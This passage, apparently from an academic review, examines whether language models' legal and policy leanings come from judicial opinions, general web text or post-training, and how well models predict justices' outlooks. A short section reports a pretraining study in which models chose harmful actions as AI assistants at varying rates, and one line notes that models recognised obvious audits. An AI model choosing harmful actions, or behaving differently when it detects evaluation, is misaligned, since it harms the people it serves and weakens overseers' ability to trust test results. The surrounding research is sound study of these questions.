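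Models can share a bias with people who are not judges. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* collected 2,304 responses and found that models and human participants were both biased against white defendants, but the models returned guilty verdicts 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the humans. Judicial opinions are an unlikely source for a bias that models share with ordinary jurors, so a model being biased in the same direction as people does not show which texts it learned the bias from.

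Liu, whose experiment on prestigious employers appeared earlier, also varied the occupation of a defendant who had stolen from patients. In earlier research, people gave high-status defendants sentences about eight months longer. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year more than a receptionist, but the other models that answered gave the two sentences within about three months of each other, some longer for the doctor and some shorter. A doctor who steals from patients also arguably abuses a greater trust, which a court could legitimately consider. In a separate task, the models rated a woman as more moral if a classmate had broken her iPad, usually by a wider margin than people did. These mixed results add little evidence that models absorb extra-legal factors from legal texts.

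The direction of a bias may also depend on how researchers pose the question. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, found that models favoured ethnic minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some groups when they compared requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, changing only the applicant's name. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no demographic effect in any of their 36 planned comparisons. The models almost always recognised an audit when it was obvious. Being first on a list helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect did.

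JudiFair presents each version separately, so the models could not compare a man with an otherwise identical woman. But the factors appear as bare statements, for example that the defendant is bisexual, and a model may respond to how odd the statement is as well as to what it says.

### Why the same models could be formalist and biased

These results seem to conflict with the appeals and the car accident case, in which most models followed the law and ignored sympathy. Part of the explanation is that the models in those cases chose an outcome, whereas here they gave a number of months. Suppose a model is 99 percent likely to affirm a conviction, and an irrelevant fact reduces the odds of affirming by 5 percent, the same percentage by which GLM-4 shortened the sentences of defendants without savings. The probability of affirming falls only to 98.9 percent, so the fact changes about one decision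 in 1,800. The 200 runs of GPT-5 on the car accident case would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size. A small effect is easier to detect in a number of months because any shift in the answer is visible, and Hu and colleagues could average the shifts over hundreds of judgments.

The law also allows more discretion in sentencing than it did in the car accident case. A model that follows every rule of Chinese criminal law may still have to choose between a sentence of 40 months and one of 60 on some basis other than those rules. It can therefore be strictly formalist where the rule is clear and still respond to irrelevant facts where it isn't.

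The experiments also tested different factors. Horvat's remorse was a subtle part of a long file, and it gave a judge a reason for mercy. Sex, hukou and savings are social categories, and a model may associate them with danger, blame or money without anything like sympathy. Posner and Saran also asked for reasons, while Hu and colleagues prohibited them. A model that must give reasons might stay closer to the rules, although Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons made little difference in their experiments.

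Finally, the models differed. Hu and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts. To separate this from the effect of the task, researchers could ask one model both whether to uphold a defendant's conviction and how long the sentence should be. If GPT-5 upheld Horvat's and Vuković's convictions equally often but gave Horvat a shorter sentence, the difference would come from how much discretion the law allows on each question, because the model and the facts would be the same.

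## Whether policy leanings come from legal text, general text or later training

In the Chinese sentencing experiments, some of the models' biases concerned facts that real judgments leave out. A third view, which builds on results like these, is that models' leanings on legal questions, including their policy leanings, come mainly from general web text and post-training rather than from legal texts.

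One argument against legal text as the main source is that court opinions make up little of the training data. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) used 8.3 million US court opinions containing 13 billion words, which would be about 0.3 percent of a pretraining corpus of six trillion tokens. In newspapers, blogs and forums, people also say which outcomes they want on abortion, guns and voting rights, while judges mostly cite doctrine. Post-training also shapes the assistant's answers directly. On this view, a model that sides with abortion clinics in court cases would do so even if it had never trained on a court opinion.

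### Where models stand among the justices

Models show political leanings when they decide real cases. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 40 models descriptions of 1,749 cases that the U.S. Supreme Court decided between 2006 and 2026, and asked each model to act as a justice and choose a side. They then placed the models and the justices on one line from liberal to conservative, based on who voted with whom. Every model was left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, and a few small models were left of Justice Jackson, who is at the liberal end of the Court. Most models still agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees about equally often, because many of the cases were unanimous or nearly so.

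The Democratic appointees lost most of the closest cases in this period. A model that took its policy leaning from the Court's majority opinions should therefore be closer to the conservative justices. This is only a weak argument against the legal corpus as the source of the leaning, because the corpus also contains dissents, older opinions and the decisions of thousands of other judges.

### Thirty-two cases and the text about them

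Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, looked for the source of models' policy leanings in pretraining text. They used a survey that asked at least 1,500 Americans about each of 32 Supreme Court cases, in plain language with two possible answers. One question was whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had sided with the churches, and 54 percent of respondents agreed with the Court (77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats).

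Xu and colleagues asked eight post-trained models the same questions. They wrote six versions of each prompt and collected five answers to each version, so every model gave 30 answers per case. A model's score for a case was the share of its 30 answers that supported the Court.

The researchers scored five public corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile) by searching each one for documents containing keywords for each case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, or marked it as unrelated. The researchers averaged the ratings for each case and converted the average to a probability, which gave each corpus 32 scores to compare with a model's 32 scores.

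The Allen Institute for AI trained two of the eight models, both versions of its OLMo, on Dolma. For the other six, the researchers had only public approximations of the training data or no data at all. Across the 32 cases, the two OLMo models' scores correlated with Dolma's at 0.63 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Neither model significantly matched the views of the public as a whole, of Democrats or of Republicans. A further test confirmed that both models were closer to Dolma than to any of these groups.

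With so few cases, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.80. Most of the models also correlated with corpora they may never have trained on. GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR too. Those three corpora have similar leanings, so the result doesn't link a model's leanings to its own training text in particular. Post-training alone could produce the correlation if the people who write and rate sample answers share the views that dominate the web.

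Llama 3 70B scored the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human annotator's (correlation 0.68). But if its own leanings bias its ratings of ambiguous documents, and OLMo has similar leanings, Dolma would appear more similar to OLMo than it is.

These were also general corpora. Xu and colleagues retrieved only documents of fewer than 4,000 words, which would exclude many full Supreme Court opinions. Their example of a retrieved document is an article about gun owners' fears under President Obama. The correlation they found therefore probably reflects what people write about the Court's cases more than what the justices write, which fits the third view well.

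*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for eight broad policy issues, such as migration and welfare, using three families of open models whose training corpora do not overlap. The models' stances correlated with those in their training documents at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before any post-training and rose only to 0.96 after the first post-training stage.

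The study covers only eight issues, even fewer than the 32 cases, and the pretraining corpora matched one another more closely (0.96) than they matched the models. It can't show that changing a corpus would change a model, but it is evidence against the idea that post-training creates these leanings from nothing. Post-training may strengthen them, because left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 2 to 1 in the pretraining corpora and by 4.5 and 6.3 to 1 in the two post-training datasets.

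### Before and after post-training

Early research looked for the source of models' political leanings mainly in pretraining. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that BERT models, an older type, were generally more socially conservative than GPT models, and suggested this was because BERT had learned more from books and less from the web. Xu and colleagues cite it for the view that post-training shifts a model's politics relatively little. They also compared OLMo with two post-training datasets and found no significant correlation, but only 15 of the 32 cases appeared in one dataset and 10 in the other. With 10 cases, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a link as strong as the one with Dolma.

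Later comparisons showed large shifts. Aldahoul and colleagues tested Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B before and after post-training, using policy questions from surveys of American voters. On their scale for 2022, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The pretrained versions of Falcon and Qwen scored near the centre, and Llama's scored −1.7. Post-training moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0, which put all three near the strong Democrats' average. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the partisan lean or substantially amplifies it.

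However, a pretrained model can score near the centre without being moderate. It will do so if it answers at random, and it may do so if it supports every proposal and the proposals are a mix of liberal and conservative. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found pretrained models near zero and assistants clearly to the left, but it warns that the pretrained models answered poorly and their estimates were very uncertain. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its pretrained version always chose whichever answer came first. The other three mostly gave the same answers when the order changed, so they weren't choosing at random. Their answers were a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions.

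Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found a possible reason for that mix. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B tended to continue a prompt in the voice the prompt suggested. After "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it wrote as the conservative think tank, and after "The ACLU fights for", it wrote as the civil liberties group. It called abortion access a right, but it called Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, a disaster. The assistant version described both organisations from the outside and gave arguments for and against abortion access.

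A pretrained model may therefore have many policy leanings, with the preceding text determining which one appears. This weakens the third view for models at that stage. A survey question resembles text from the general web, but the opening pages of a judicial opinion resemble other judicial opinions. The model will draw on those even if they make up only 0.3 percent of its corpus.

Tam also identified a direction in the assistant's internal activity that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across 84 prompts, the pretrained version's positions along this direction covered a range of 1.75, compared with 0.40 for the assistant. Because the direction was derived from the assistant, positions along it may not have the same political meaning in the pretrained version. But pushing the assistant's activity along it could still make its text more partisan,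 though not always toward the expected party. Post-training had apparently hidden the partisan pattern without removing it, and it might do the same to a sympathy absorbed from judicial opinions.

This assistant wrote neutral text, yet many studies find that assistants lean left. Tam attributes the difference to questionnaires, which force a model to choose when it would otherwise set out both sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that models in three families gave more neutral answers after post-training. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the share rose from 3 to 22 percent. A judge can't give a neutral answer, so an assistant that must affirm or reverse a ruling may show a lean that it wouldn't show if a user asked it to discuss the case.

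The choice of post-training data can change a model's stances even when the pretraining is identical. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two public collections of sample answers, Alpaca and WildChat (real conversations with GPT-3.5). On immigration, WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but made supportive answers 15 points more likely.

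Most of the change in the models' values came early in fine-tuning. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers seldom altered those values, because both answers in a pair usually expressed similar ones. This later training could change the models' values when Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose answers clearly expressed different ones.

Post-training data may come from a small and unusual group of people. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) trace ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to the Nigerian and Kenyan workers who produced much of its post-training data. They argue that post-training moves a model further from ordinary usage than pretraining biases do, though they don't measure the two effects.

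### One contract and five models

If legal text were the main source of models' leanings, models from different developers should lean in similar ways, because they probably train on many of the same court opinions. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, tested five models on *efficient breach*, breaking a contract because another deal would pay more even after fully compensating the other party, and collected 158,388 decisions. Rizner is a product manager at Filevine, a legal software company that issued the study as a working paper and has a commercial interest in how lawyers choose AI systems.

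Rizner, in an article also called *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports that GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time, even though every model correctly calculated that breach became worthwhile at about $2,001. Legal writers also disagree about deliberate breach. Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom the realists admired, thought a duty to keep a contract meant only that you must pay damages if you break it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks a deliberate breach wrongs the other party in a way that money can't fully repair.

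Text that all the models share can't by itself explain a gap of 96 percentage points. Post-training is the obvious candidate for what differs. A model could learn both Holmes's view and Shiffrin's from the same corpus, and its developer's post-training could then favour one. Developers may also filter the same texts differently or repeat some more often. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes how hard these causes are to separate, because a developer's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies.

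Shared text better explains what the models had in common. A clause fixing the damages in advance made them 8.9 percentage points more likely, on average, to recommend breach. People reacted the same way in earlier experiments, so the models may have learned this from ordinary writing about promises as easily as from contract cases.

When the researchers told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less often. Rizner calls this instruction unstable because it moved the models in opposite directions. But if these changes apply to the rates above, the two models ended at about 28 and 50 percent, much closer than before, as one would expect if the instruction led both to rely on a similar idea of how lawyers advise clients. GPT-5, however, stayed at 100 percent.

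### Whether opinions could act like economics answers

Legal text could still be a source of policy leanings if training on one subject can change a model's views on others. Graham and colleagues, whose economics experiment came up earlier, tested this. They had Claude Opus 4 answer the same 200 economics questions from a right-leaning and a left-leaning standpoint, without mentioning parties or politicians. Every answer was factually defensible. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one set or the other and asked it about subjects the training had not covered.

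The unmodified GPT-4.1 scored the answers to each question *p* from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers calculated

Δ(*p*) = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

*Breadth* is the range of subjects on which the average Δ clearly differs from zero. Across the political subjects it was not taught, GPT-4.1 moved 0.186 to the right after training on the right-leaning answers and 0.168 to the left after training on the left-leaning ones. The shifts extended to criminal justice and the environment, and even to food choices and vacation planning, but answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed.

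Three other models gave almost the same scores, so the result does not depend on using GPT-4.1 as the scorer. The shift was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, which moved 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. It was also smaller on an outside set of opinion questions, where GPT-4.1's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

*Amplification* is how much further fine-tuning moves a model than examples in the prompt do. Graham and colleagues measured it by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and telling it to respond in the same way. This produced most of the fine-tuning shift on economics, but usually much less of it on other subjects. So even if putting a few opinions in a prompt doesn't change an assistant's leanings, training on opinions might still change them.

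Mixing in an equal number of neutral, ordinary assistant answers reduced the effect. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original on all ten political subjects, while the right-leaning model differed significantly on only two.

Opinions would need a consistent slant to have the same effect. All 200 answers in a set leaned the same way, whereas a legal corpus contains opinions by judges with opposing views, and dissents as well as majority opinions. Opposite slants may largely cancel out, though a corpus from one court or one period could lean clearly one way. Balance is also hard to define. Graham and colleagues wrote a third set of answers meant to be balanced, and it still moved GPT-4.1 to the right of its starting position.

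The slant would also have to persist through far more dilution. Mixing in an equal amount of other text removed about half of the left-leaning shift, and in the six-trillion-piece corpus, opinions would be mixed with more than 300 times as much other text. Fine-tuning a finished model on opinions alone would avoid this dilution, but it would not show the effect of ordinary pretraining.

Court opinions are also documents written by other people, while Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that it was supposed to give itself. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), found that training on documents can be enough to shift a model's answers. They continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers to political questions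 in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

However, state media praise the government openly, while a judge's policy leaning may appear only in the pattern of outcomes. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents with sample answers as ways to teach a model compassion for animals, and found significant differences. But the model trained on documents received about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the amount of text, rather than its format, may explain the differences.

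### Training with and without opinions

Researchers could separate the sources by pretraining two models identically, except that one corpus includes court opinions and the other replaces them with an equal amount of different text. They would test both models on the same cases before and after identical post-training. The table gives invented figures for the average probability that each of the four versions assigns to the liberal outcome.

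| Pretraining corpus | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| With opinions | 48% | 63% |
| Without opinions | 54% | 64% |

In this example, training on opinions makes a liberal outcome 6 percentage points less likely before post-training but only 1 point less likely afterwards. Post-training raises that likelihood by 10 points in the model that never trained on opinions. If 50 percent is neutral for these cases, that model's 4-point lean before post-training comes from general text. The third view would be right about the finished assistant, but it would leave out the influence of legal text on the pretrained model.

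Removing the opinions would also remove much of what a model knows about law, and that loss alone may move its answers towards 50 percent. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the amount of case law the same and changing who wrote it. They might train one model mainly on opinions by Republican-appointed judges and another mainly on opinions by Democratic-appointed judges. They would need several training runs for each condition, because two runs on the same text can differ by chance. They should also present each case both as a plain question and as the opening of an opinion, since a pretrained model may lean differently in the two settings.

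*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with text about AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 550 billion word pieces. One corpus had the usual amount of writing about AI, and another had most of it removed. A third had the usual writing plus artificial documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1 percent of the text. Each model then had to choose between acceptable and harmful actions as an AI assistant.

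The model trained on the usual text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the model trained without text about AI and 9 percent for the one trained with the added documents. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34 percent for the model trained on the usual text and 9 percent for the one trained with the added documents. A small share of the pretraining text therefore made a difference that remained after post-training.

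The effect of pretraining can also reverse after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained another model with added documents in which AI systems behave badly. Before post-training, it chose the harmful action more often than the model trained on the usual text (51 percent of the time against 45), but after post-training it chose it less often than that model. So even if training on opinions made a pretrained model more lenient, the assistant built from it might be no more lenient than others, or even less lenient.

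Tice and colleagues' documents also described AI systems, and they tested the models in that role, whereas judicial opinions describe the decisions of human judges. An assistant might apply what it learned from opinions to itself only when a user tells it to act as a judge. Tice and colleagues got most of the improvement by adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so researchers could run a legal version of the experiment by adding opinions to an existing model at that stage instead of training one from scratch.

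Some matched legal models already exist. SaulLM-7B-Base is Mistral 7B, a general model, with further pretraining on 30 billion word pieces, mostly legislation and case law from the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (2024) compared which words the two models attend to in a legal text, but not which outcomes they favour. If SaulLM-7B-Base leaned further than Mistral 7B on the 32 Supreme Court questions, the extra legal text would be the likely cause, though the effect could come from the legislation rather than the case law.

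*Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) compared BERT models of equal size whose training data ranged from no legal text to only legal text. One was trained only on 3.4 million American court decisions. BERT models fill in missing words, so researchers could hide the word "affirmed" or "reversed" at the end of an appeal's facts and compare the probabilities each model gives to the two words. These models have had no post-training as assistants, so any difference between them would have to come from their pretraining.

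## What models can tell about judges' outlooks and types of situation

Post-training can hide what a model has learned about judges, so its own verdicts are a poor guide to what it knows. Researchers can learn more by asking it to describe judges or predict their decisions. They have done this most thoroughly for judges' views on how to decide cases.

### Reading an outlook from an opinion

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test called LePhilBench from 489 cases that the U.S. Supreme Court decided between December 2005 and June 2025. Each case has one opinion of the Court and one dissent. A law professor helped design the test's 14 dimensions, each of which contrasts two views. Examples are strict application of rules versus attention to consequences, the text of a law versus its purpose, and modern American conservatism versus liberalism.

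Three annotators who had studied jurisprudence read both opinions in 110 of the cases. For each opinion, they chose one of the two views on each of the 14 dimensions or answered "hard to say", which produced 9,240 labels. On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69 percent of the time.

Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, labelled the opinions about as consistently as the annotators did. On the five dimensions where the annotators agreed most, they agreed with each other 76 to 81 percent of the time, and the models agreed with them 75 to 79 percent. The models also answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators were divided.

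This tests only whether models can recognise an outlook that an opinion expresses. The models were instructed to judge only the reasoning and not to infer a justice's views from the outcome or the justice's reputation. Labelling whether an opinion leans conservative or liberal, the dimension closest to a policy leaning, was among the hardest tasks, while labelling whether it favours rules or consequences was among the easiest. Annotators agreed on the conservative or liberal label only 53 percent of the time, and models agreed with annotators 54 percent of the time. Realists would expect this, since they thought judges seldom write down their views on policy. Low agreement could also mean that many disputes have little to do with either ideology.

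### Predicting a justice without the name

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether models could use an outlook to predict a decision. They had each model label a justice's earlier opinions on 14 dimensions, counting one view on each as −1 and the other as +1. They dropped every "hard to say" label and averaged the rest. A justice who had favoured text over purpose in eight opinions and purpose over text in two would score −0.6 on that dimension. The model then had to predict the justice's answer to a yes-or-no legal question in a new case. It received the 14 averages and the facts of the case, but not the justice's name or which side the justice had taken.

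Each case appeared twice, once with the profile of the justice who wrote for the Court and once with the profile of the justice who wrote the dissent. The two had given opposite answers. If *c* is the share of the Court's authors for whom a model predicts the Court's answer, and *d* is the share of dissenters for whom it predicts that same answer, then

accuracy = ½ + (*c* − *d*) / 2

Without a profile, the model receives the same text both times, so *c* equals *d* and its accuracy is 50 percent regardless of its legal knowledge. With profiles, the models predicted the Court's answer for 82.9 percent of the judges who wrote for the Court and 59.4 percent of the dissenters. Their accuracy therefore rose by about 12 percentage points, to 61.7 percent. If the profiles had only made the predictions less reliable, *c* and *d* would have fallen by the same amount and accuracy would have stayed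 at 50 percent.

The gain ranged from 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Even with a profile, the models were wrong about most dissenters.

Zheng and colleagues also checked how much of the gain came from ideology. In a version that gave recent opinions more weight, the average gain was 11.9 points with all 14 dimensions and 10.1 without the one on conservatism and liberalism. A policy leaning could still be the main cause, because the other dimensions include judicial activism, formal equality and deference to government, on which liberals and conservatives often differ. When the models received only one dimension at a time, each of the 14 dimensions except the justice's attitude to precedent improved their predictions.

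### Whether the models remembered the cases

Without a profile, the models gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time. Always choosing the more common answer, "yes" or "no", would have matched the Court only 57 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues write that the models "mostly recall" the Court's answer.

That is probably right. The Court had decided all of these cases by June 2025, and the models came out in 2026. News reports and blogs discuss its rulings, and Xu and colleagues found plenty of such writing in training corpora. Zambrano lists seven earlier attempts to predict the Court's decisions. Six were right between 70 and 81 percent of the time. The seventh reached 92 percent, but on an unclear number of cases. It would be surprising if ten general-purpose models averaged 91 percent by legal reasoning alone on cases that divided the justices.

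The instructions barred the models from using information from the actual opinion or outcome, but a model may be unable to separate recall from inference. Choosing the Court's side was also sensible, because the prompt was about how "a U.S. Supreme Court justice" would answer, and most justices join the majority.

Memorisation might also explain part of the 12-point gain. A model that has memorised a conservative ruling and is given the profile of a liberal justice can predict that the justice dissented without working out how that justice would approach the legal question. It might also identify the justice and recall the vote. Withholding the name makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since only 15 justices wrote the opinions in the collection.

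Zheng and colleagues suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases and with altered profiles. The cleanest test would use cases that the Court has heard but not yet decided. Researchers could record each model's predictions for every justice, with and without profiles, and check them against the rulings when they come out. If the gain from the profiles stayed near 12 points, memory of outcomes could not explain it.

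Even then, the results would show only that the models had learned what a judge's outlook is, not that it affects their own decisions. GPT-4o kept affirming even when Posner and Saran told it to decide as a realist. Many of the 14 dimensions also concern legal method. A justice who reads statutes literally is following a view of what the law is, so a model that has learned this about a justice has not necessarily learned an extra-legal factor.

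### Personal patterns in rulings and citations

Individual judges leave patterns in legal texts that go beyond the views they state. Two studies used conventional machine-learning models to isolate these patterns in different ways.

Zambrano used the same prediction methods for his general model and his thirteen single-judge models, but varied whose rulings each was trained on. The models received only facts available before a decision, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child preferred and whether either parent had a history of abuse. He then tested every model on cases it had not been trained on, from its own judge and from the others.

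The judges mostly sat in different cities, so a pattern that fails to transfer from one judge to another might come from the local court rather than the judge. Comparisons between two judges in Caen, or two in Lyon, are better evidence of a personal pattern. Training on a single judge's rulings also did not always give better results. In two runs of one method, the general model beat four of the thirteen single-judge models in the first run and two in the second. The test sets were small, with as few as 62 rulings, and many cases involved several children. If the ruling on one child was in the training data and the ruling on a sibling was in the test set, the scores would be too high.

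American federal trial courts allow a stronger study design because they assign cases to judges at random. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, collected 112,312 civil cases dating back to 1880. To check that the assignments were random, they compared the types of case each judge received with those received by other judges in the same region and decade. Only 0.7 percent of the comparisons departed from what chance would produce. Yet one judge ruled for the plaintiff in 107 of 158 cases (68 percent) and another in 20 of 330 (6 percent), compared with about 25 percent overall.

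Mahari and Lera then looked to judges' citations for the source of such differences. They took the first tenth of each judge's cases, counted how often the judge cited each of the most popular precedents, and compressed the counts into 30 numbers. They used these numbers to predict the outcomes of the judge's later cases. Because the citations came from earlier cases, they could not contain the outcomes being predicted. On a test set in which plaintiffs won exactly half the time, the most confident predictions were right more than 65 percent of the time.

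*Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* and *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* were among the most informative citations in civil rights cases. Scholars think these two 1986 decisions make it easier for defendants to end a case early, and judges who cited them unusually often tended to rule against plaintiffs. Judges who often cited *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, which helps employees recover lost pay after discrimination, tended to rule for plaintiffs.

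These citations may also reveal when and where a judge worked. A judge whose early cases all predate 1986 could not have cited *Anderson* or *Celotex* in them, and plaintiffs have won less often over time in most kinds of case. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that a judge's court is a likely confounder, since random assignment makes judges comparable only within a court.

The pattern was also hard to detect for most judges. Among 224 judges with enough cases to test, the citations predicted outcomes significantly better than chance for 22 and significantly worse for 2. Luck alone would have produced about 11 of each. After correcting for the number of tests, Mahari and Lera estimated that 6 to 8 percent of the judges were predictable.

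Training directly rewards a language model for learning such habits, because citations are part of the text it must predict. If an opinion begins with the judge's name, a model that has learned which precedents that judge prefers will predict the later citations better. It could then associate the name and the citations with outcomes. Neither study tested whether language models do this.

### What people and models find unreasonable

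Fairness intuitions are harder to study because judges rarely label them. The closest evidence comes from ordinary people's judgments of what is reasonable. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three experiments on language models and collected roughly 10,000 simulated judgments.

Arbel wanted to avoid two misleading kinds of success. A model might reproduce a memorised rule, or it might infer from two versions of a story shown side by side what difference the researcher expected. He therefore put each version in a separate session with no memory of the others, varied the details across sessions as in a randomised trial, and compared the average answers. In about half of the sessions, the model played a particular person, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner who leaned Democratic.

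In the first experiment, someone caused an accident after failing to take a precaution. The story said that either 90 or 10 percent of people take the precaution, and that it was either cheap or expensive. Textbooks emphasise cost. Under a formula associated with Judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss it would cause. Common practice counts as evidence of what is reasonable but doesn't settle the question.

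Participants in Christopher Jaeger's original study cared much more about common practice. The table shows how much each change raised their negligence ratings on a 21-point scale, and how much it raised the models'.

| Who judged | Most people take the precaution | The precaution is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Models playing a person | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Models without a role | 8.5 | 6.8 |

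The effect of cost on people's judgments could have been due to chance. The models ranked cost and common practice in the same order as people did but gave both more weight. When the prompt assigned no role, the models gave cost nearly as much weight as common practice, which is closer to the textbook view. A model may have learned both how people talk about carelessness and how lawyers analyse it, and the prompt may determine which has more influence.

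The second experiment was about consent. A customer bought an item only to earn reward points and planned to give it away. The shop assistant lied about either the points or what the item was. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but they also thought the customer had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Seven of the eight models showed the same difference in consent, and seven showed the same difference in importance.

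Arbel concludes that the models learned these patterns from everyday discussion, because legal doctrine contradicts them. For consent, the contradiction is less clear than he suggests. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which he cites, treats consent as ineffective when someone has lied about the essential character of the conduct. A model could have learned from legal texts that such lies are especially serious.

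Separate sessions don't remove every clue, either. If a story mentions what 90 percent of people do, a reader may treat this as important even without seeing another version. The original experiments also appeared in law reviews, so some models may have been trained on their conclusions. Arbel accepts that he cannot rule out all such leakage.

The third experiment allowed the models to be compared with both laypeople and legally trained respondents from Harvard and Yale. In its scenario, a company charged a $2.99 fee that its sales material had said did not exist but its fine print allowed. Both groups thought a court was fairly likely to enforce the fee. They rated the customer's consent lower and the fee's fairness lowest. All eight models gave the same order. Overall, five models were closer to the laypeople and three to the legally trained group, a split that could easily be chance. On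 fairness alone, the models rated the fee lower than laypeople did and tended to be closer to the legally trained respondents.

Models can therefore reproduce some of the considerations behind people's sense of what is reasonable, but not the weight people give them. None of the three experiments involved judges deciding cases. The realists thought professional training shapes a judge's reaction to the facts, so a model that has learned laypeople's intuitions may still have to learn how judges' intuitions differ.

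### Whether models group cases by facts or by doctrine

There is little direct evidence on whether models learn situation types. The closest work is on *case retrieval*, the task of finding earlier cases relevant to a new one. If models had learned situation types, they should be able to match cases with similar facts even when the opinions used different words and cited different rules.

*What About the Precedent* (2021) measured how much the arguments and facts of cited precedents helped trained models predict the outcomes of new cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Lord Halsbury, an English judge, held that a precedent's arguments determine its effect on later cases, while the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart emphasised its facts. The arguments shared 0.38 nats of information with the outcome, and the facts shared 0.18. By comparison, remorse provided about 0.05 nats in the invented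 appeals.

The facts were more informative for some provisions, and the researchers present some evidence that the legal concept is less straightforward in those provisions. This fits the realists' view that facts matter most where the law is doubtful, but it is far from enough to show that models recognise situation types.

*ECtHR-PCR* (2024) found a similar difference when searching for precedents from the same court. Systems did better when they searched only the legal reasoning in earlier cases than when they searched only the facts, or even the whole document. But the reasoning section repeats the facts that the judges considered important, so this result doesn't separate the effect of doctrine from that of the fact pattern. A judge who relied on a situation type would probably mention its main features there too.

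*When Rules Learn* (2026) compared keyword search with three models that turn each case into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar cases receive similar lists. On a collection of Chinese cases, keyword search found more of the relevant ones on average than any of the three models, two of which had extra training on legal text. Keyword search only matches shared words, so it can't recognize a type of situation, such as a buyer regretting a purchase. Its success is weak evidence against the models having learned such types, because an embedding may discard details that the model behind it could use when reading the whole text.

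Other retrieval studies don't separate the two kinds of similarity:

- *LegalSearchLM* (2025) follows legal experts in treating cases as similar when they share the legal elements of a crime, which rewards grouping by doctrine.
- *ReaKase-8B* (2025) combines facts, legal issues and decisions in one representation.
- *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of judicial tasks, asks models to choose precedents that are both doctrinally relevant and factually similar.

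Research on models' internal workings has not filled the gap. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* examined which words drove the answers of four BERT models, and traced most of the differences between the models to how each one splits words into pieces. The models had to recognise sentences that overrule earlier law and match citations with holdings. Neither task required them to recognise a type of situation.

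### A test for situation types

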